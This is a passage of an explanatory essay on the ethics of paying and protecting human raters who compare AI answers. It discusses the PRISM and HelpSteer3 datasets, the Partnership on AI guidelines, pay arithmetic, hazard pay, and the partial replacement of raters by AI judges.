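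The privacy checks were careful but narrow. Software searched participants' writing for phone numbers and email addresses and flagged 167 pieces. The researchers read these and found no personal details. Like the chatbot companies' filters, this search would miss a story that identifies someone without naming them. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the conversations are highly personal and that some risk of identification remains.

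That risk is greatest for participants from small groups. Only one participant lived in Iceland, where Prolific had 11 eligible workers. Anyone who knew those workers could probably identify the participant from their age, gender and a few sentences about their personal values.

The researchers promise to remove a person's data within 30 days of verifying a request, even after publication. This promise goes further than the consent form, but they can't delete copies that others have already downloaded.

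### Gaps in the sample and differences between groups

PRISM's sample is much broader than the small, mostly white group of raters for Anthropic's early assistant, but 65% of its participants were white, 59% had a university degree, and 42% were born in the United States or Britain. No participants lived in India, China, Nigeria or Kenya. All the eligible African workers on Prolific were in South Africa, and 94% of the participants from the Middle East were born in Israel. About 99% of the text is in English.

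The differences between groups are real but modest. Older people talked more about elections and travel, and people in every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. The researchers tested many links between identity and topic, and 11% were statistically significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%.

Rankings of the models also depended on who judged them. One model rose seven places when only African participants counted, another fell seven places in Asia, and a third fell four in the United States. The regional results cover few countries, so the African ranking mostly reflects South African participants. People within the same group also disagreed, and individuals still differed when they asked the same question, such as whether God exists.

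To test whether this matters for users, the researchers repeatedly drew groups of raters, let each group choose its favourite model, and measured how well that choice suited everyone else. Small groups were more likely to choose badly, and groups made up only of men tended to choose models that suited other people less well. In the American data, 100 white raters seemed to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than 100 representative raters did, but worse for people who weren't white. A developer that looked only at average satisfaction would therefore have had no reason to recruit raters who weren't white.

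No model was people's first choice more than half the time. In the American sample, the most popular model was their first choice 45% of the time when they saw it beside up to three others.

### Commercial practice: HelpSteer3

The chip company NVIDIA built a larger dataset through vendors. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Scale AI supplied the raters for general, scientific and programming questions, and the company Translated supplied those for 13 languages other than English.

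NVIDIA relied on the vendors for most of the protections. Both vendors completed an ethical review before the work began and obtained raters' consent to use their data for training models. The consent was more specific than PRISM's about model training, the use that matters most to a commercial developer, but the review was less independent than Oxford's.

The paper's account of pay is vague. Scale AI says its pay is fair, competitive and adjusted for skill and local living costs, but the paper gives no rates. Translated says its active raters earn at least the local minimum wage. It also limits new sign-ups so that raters spend less unpaid time looking for work, which addresses the empty queues that raters described on Scale AI's Outlier. Both vendors offer ways to dispute decisions. These are the vendors' own descriptions, and the paper doesn't report how many disputes raters won.

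NVIDIA did more than PRISM to keep disturbing material away from raters. It used software and manual checks to remove profanity, illegal content, stereotypes and personal information, then told raters to flag and skip anything the checks had missed. The instructions also excluded requests for medical or legal advice, including a question from someone who feels suicidal. This spares the raters, but a model can't learn from the resulting data how to answer that person, so another developer or group of raters has to handle such requests.

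PRISM kept disagreements between raters, while NVIDIA discarded comparisons on which raters differed widely, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that someone had missed something. Discarding such comparisons is reasonable for computer code but less so for matters of taste.

### The Partnership on AI's guidelines

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies, universities and charities, published the best-known voluntary standard for this work. Its *Data Enrichment Sourcing Guidelines* (2022) tell developers to pay at least the local living wage, run a pilot, match raters to the task, test the instructions, and give raters a way to ask questions and contest rejected work. Pay should cover the time raters spend on training and reading instructions, and developers should refuse payment only for obvious abuse or fraud.

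Google DeepMind helped develop the guidelines and adopted them across the organization, according to Partnership on AI's *AI is powered by data enrichment workers…*. It added a step to its internal review that separates studies of research participants from data work, and decided to use only vendors in regions where workers receive cash rather than vouchers (Partnership on AI's *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration*). Some of its researchers worried about the cost and delay (Partnership on AI's *Reactions, Impact, and Next Steps*). This is decent evidence that a large developer can work with the guidelines, but it comes from the two organizations that wrote them and doesn't establish that raters ended up better paid.

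Data workers elsewhere are less well protected. A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute concludes that AI researchers follow ethical norms for data workers inconsistently. Interconnects' *Challenges operationalizing responsible AI in open RLHF research* gives a buyer's account from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Its team bought preference data without full knowledge of raters' pay and conditions, and the question "did not lead the conversation" because the team needed the data urgently. As a precaution, the team paid extra for raters in the United States. This probably reduced the risk of very low pay, but it also took the work away from people in poorer countries who may have wanted it.

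Public reporting has not filled the gap. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked developers whether they disclose what they pay for data labour. The index's average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least (*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Some of the fall may reflect new questions and newly assessed companies. Partnership on AI's draft *Transparency Template* (2024) lists what a fuller report would contain, including unpaid time, appeals against suspension, support for people who see traumatic material, and the data that companies collect about workers.

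### A practical protocol

The table combines these practices with remedies for the problems in earlier cases.

| Measure | Harm it addresses | Main cost | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for all time spent | Unpaid training, waiting and checking | About a third more pay in the example below | Strong for earnings, which rise by simple arithmetic |
| Previews and warnings | Agreeing without knowing what the work contains | A few minutes per rater | Fair for informing choices, poor for reducing distress |
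| Exposure limits | Long contact with disturbing material | More raters to recruit and train | Plausible, with little direct evidence |
| Refusal without penalty | Pressure to continue | Pay for skipped tasks, and some misuse | HelpSteer3 shows that skipping is workable |
| Independent counselling | Lasting distress | Therapists' fees and paid time off | Little direct evidence for raters |
| Appeals | Wrongful rejection or suspension | Reviewers' time | Depends on how often reviewers correct mistakes |
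| Minimal monitoring | Surveillance | Some undetected cheating | Encouraging but weak evidence from PRISM |
| Debriefing | Being misled or steered | A few minutes per rater | Informs raters, but its effect on trust is uncertain |
| Withdrawal before training | Losing control of one's data | A short delay | Strong if training really waits |
| Collective representation | Having no say over conditions | Staff time and probably higher wages | Good from other industries, thin for raters |

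A preview could show two or three typical passages, with the worst details described rather than quoted, and how often such passages occur. Experiments in other settings have mostly found that content warnings don't make upsetting material less upsetting. The reason to give warnings is to let people turn the job down. They can do so freely only if they have other work at the same pay and are paid for the time they spent reading a task before refusing it.

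Limiting each rater's exposure means that more people are exposed if the amount of work stays the same. If 40 raters each spend eight hours a day on graphic text, a two-hour limit would require 160 people to do the same work. Sharing the work protects everyone if harm rises steeply with hours of exposure, but it may put more people at risk if a single passage can cause lasting harm. A vendor could find out which is closer to the truth by introducing the limit in some randomly chosen teams a few months before the others and comparing the raters' health.

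One paid hour of counselling a week takes up 2.5% of a 40-hour week, and the therapist's fee is an additional cost. The therapist shouldn't report to the rater's manager, and the rater's quota should be lowered to allow for the hour. Otherwise the vendor may offer counselling that nobody has time to attend, as Sama's workers in Nairobi said happened to them. Vendors could publish attendance figures, which would at least show whether people use the service.

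Reviewing appeals probably takes little time. If raters complete 10,000 four-minute tasks, the vendor rejects 2% and raters contest half of the rejections, a reviewer who spends six minutes on each appeal needs ten hours, or 1.5% of the time the raters spent. The reviewer should be someone other than the person or system that made the first decision.

PRISM offers some support for light monitoring. Its researchers asked participants not to use AI to write their answers, explained why, and warned that they wouldn't pay anyone who did. They then read 100 randomly chosen pieces of text and judged that none came from an AI system. People are poor at spotting machine-written text, which has become harder to spot since 2023, so the check doesn't prove that everyone complied. The result still suggests that a developer can begin with a request and a spot check before recording raters' screens.

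Debriefing matters most when a study has planted false answers or tried to influence its raters. Telling raters what happened lets them decide whether to leave their data in, as long as training hasn't begun. PRISM's 14 days would be enough time for most people to decide if the developer sent a reminder.

Individual raters can't easily enforce any of this. TechEquity (2025) argues that unions are the most effective way for workers to influence technology at work, but only a minority of American workers belong to one. American competition law can also prevent freelance raters, as independent contractors, from bargaining together over prices. Some workers have instead organized across borders, as in the Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators (Roosevelt Institute, *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance*, 2026). Until raters have a union, a developer could ask them to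 elect representatives who see the results of pilots and can object to a quota, but this would give raters little power if the developer were free to ignore those representatives.

### Paying by the task and paying for total time

Suppose a developer wants 10,000 comparisons from 200 raters, 50 each, and intends to pay a living wage of $18 an hour. In a pilot, the median time for a comparison is 4 minutes and the average is 4.3, while the slowest raters take 6. Each rater also spends 50 minutes on instructions, practice and finding tasks.

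The simplest method is to pay for the median 4 minutes, or $1.20 per comparison. The guidelines also spread the other 50 minutes over the 50 tasks, which raises this to 5 minutes and $1.50 per comparison. The table compares these with a rate high enough for the slowest raters and with hourly pay.

| Method | Hourly pay at median speed | Hourly pay of the slowest | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.20 per task, for task time only | $14.40 | $10.29 | $12,000 |
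| $1.50 per task, for all time at median speed | $18.00 | $12.86 | $15,000 |
| $2.10 per task, for all time at the slowest speed | $25.20 | $18.00 | $21,000 |
| $18 an hour for all time | $18.00 | $18.00 | $15,900 |

The first method appears to offer a living wage, but raters who work at or below the median speed earn less than that. The second still underpays about half the raters, which is why the Partnership on AI discourages setting rates by a simple median. Hourly pay is the cheapest way to guarantee everyone $18 an hour. It costs $3,900 more than the first method, or 39 cents per comparison.

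Hourly pay rewards people for working slowly, but payment by the task rewards them for rushing. Hourly pay also requires the developer to record raters' time, though the times at which a rater opens and submits each task should be enough for most projects.

The living wage also varies by place. PRISM paid everyone the same £9 for the same work, but that bought much more in some countries than in others. A local living wage covers people's needs but pays a rater in Nairobi less than one in New York for the same judgement. A reasonable compromise is to pay all of a project's raters one rate that is a living wage wherever they live. For some projects this would mean a large raise in poorer countries, and a developer might respond by hiring only in rich ones, as Hugging Face's team did for other reasons.

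### High pay for risky work

Worries about undue influence conflict with demands for better pay only when the work is dangerous, because people doing harmless tasks, such as comparing recipes, don't need protection from high pay.

When raters have to view graphic material, keeping pay low to avoid tempting people is a poor solution. Someone who badly needs money will often accept the job anyway, and then she bears the same risk for less. Adults take dangerous jobs in mining and fishing for higher wages, and we don't usually think that cutting their pay would show them more respect. Trials that offered patients different sums to join medical studies have found little sign that larger payments made them disregard risk. However, few of those patients were as short of money as some raters are, and they had doctors who could explain the risks.

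The concern that pay tempts people to take risks still has some merit when the size of the risk is unknown, as it is for reading abusive text all day. A developer should therefore decide whether the work is safe enough before deciding what to pay. A bonus doesn't make the exposure acceptable for a poor volunteer if an independent reviewer wouldn't approve it for a well-off one.

Once the risk is acceptable, part of the compensation can be shorter hours. A rater who earns $144 for eight hours of ordinary comparisons could earn the same amount for a five-hour shift that includes graphic text. That would raise her hourly pay to $28.80 and reduce her exposure, whereas Sama's monthly bonus for explicit content didn't shorten the hours. She could also refuse the graphic work without lowering her daily income. This is only a partial answer, because some people would use the free hours for a second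 job that might be just as bad.

### Asking more of under-represented groups

González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue on ethical and practical grounds for a wider range of raters. They reason that people's social position affects what they notice, so a varied group catches errors and biases that a uniform one misses, and members of marginalized groups may be especially good at spotting them. PRISM's experiments with choosing a model give this some support.

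Recruiting for balanced representation draws more heavily on small groups. PRISM recruited 77 people in New Zealand, where Prolific had 389 eligible workers, and 386 in the United States, where it had more than 36,000. About one in five eligible workers in New Zealand took part, compared with one in 94 in the United States. If every developer wanted balanced data, members of small groups would receive far more requests than others. For many people in New Zealand, these requests would simply mean more paid work, but they would be a heavier demand on a transgender or Black rater if the task were to read insults aimed at people like her and explain why they hurt.

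Developers could give extra statistical weight to the few answers they have from a group instead of recruiting more of its members. This spares other members but makes the result depend on a handful of people, and PRISM's rankings were unstable even with 100 raters. A better approach is to recruit enough people, let them choose their topics, and pay them for explanations as well as ratings. Developers don't need anyone from the targeted group to confirm that an obviously hateful message is hateful.

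Participants' views also have to affect what developers do. Kirk and colleagues call participation in PRISM "thin" because they could ask for people's views but couldn't give them any power over the models that companies release. They also note that raters usually get no share of the profits. A developer can at least report back to participants on what they said and what changed as a result, and it should probably stop asking for their views if nothing changed.

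### Replacing raters with AI

An AI system can compare answers without being upset by them. Anthropic's constitutional AI method, published in 2022, used a model to judge which replies were less harmful according to a list of written principles, while people still judged helpfulness. Some public datasets from 2023 relied entirely on OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of human raters.

Wang and colleagues explain why NVIDIA still used human raters in 2025. GPT-4 chose the better answer 86% of the time on a standard test, well below reward models trained on good human data, and it tended to choose its own answers and those of similar models. They also point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists despite having the strongest models. Developers can often check answers in mathematics and programming automatically, without a human or AI rater, but they can't do this for a story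 or a piece of advice.

By 2026 AI systems supplied a growing share of comparisons, but developers don't publish the proportion. Current AI judges are far more capable than GPT-4, so its weaknesses are a poor guide to theirs. People are still needed, and specialists on platforms such as Outlier could still earn high rates. This suggests that AI has taken over more of the routine judging than of the expert work, although nobody can be sure without figures from the developers.

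The case for replacing human labelers with AI is strongest for disturbing material. Suppose an AI system can confidently label 900 of every 1,000 abusive passages, leaving 100 for people. Human exposure and paid work both fall by 90%, though people still need to check some of the AI's confident labels, and the ambiguous passages left to them may be no easier to read. At the 45 to 75 cents a passage that OpenAI paid Sama by the workers' figures, the developer would save $405 to $675 on the other 900, less the cost of running the AI. It could spend some of this on notice, retraining or safer work for the people it no longer needs, who may otherwise be worse off than before.

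Replacing raters with a model is harder to defend where the raters are there to speak for the public. Little is lost when a model, rather than a person, applies a company's written policy to a new case. But predicting what Chileans think about abortion is no substitute for asking them, even if the prediction is usually right, because people who are never asked have no chance to disagree with it. Kirk and colleagues suggest using their data to adjust AI judges to a wider range of people. That would make the judges more representative for a while, but opinions change, so someone would have to keep asking.
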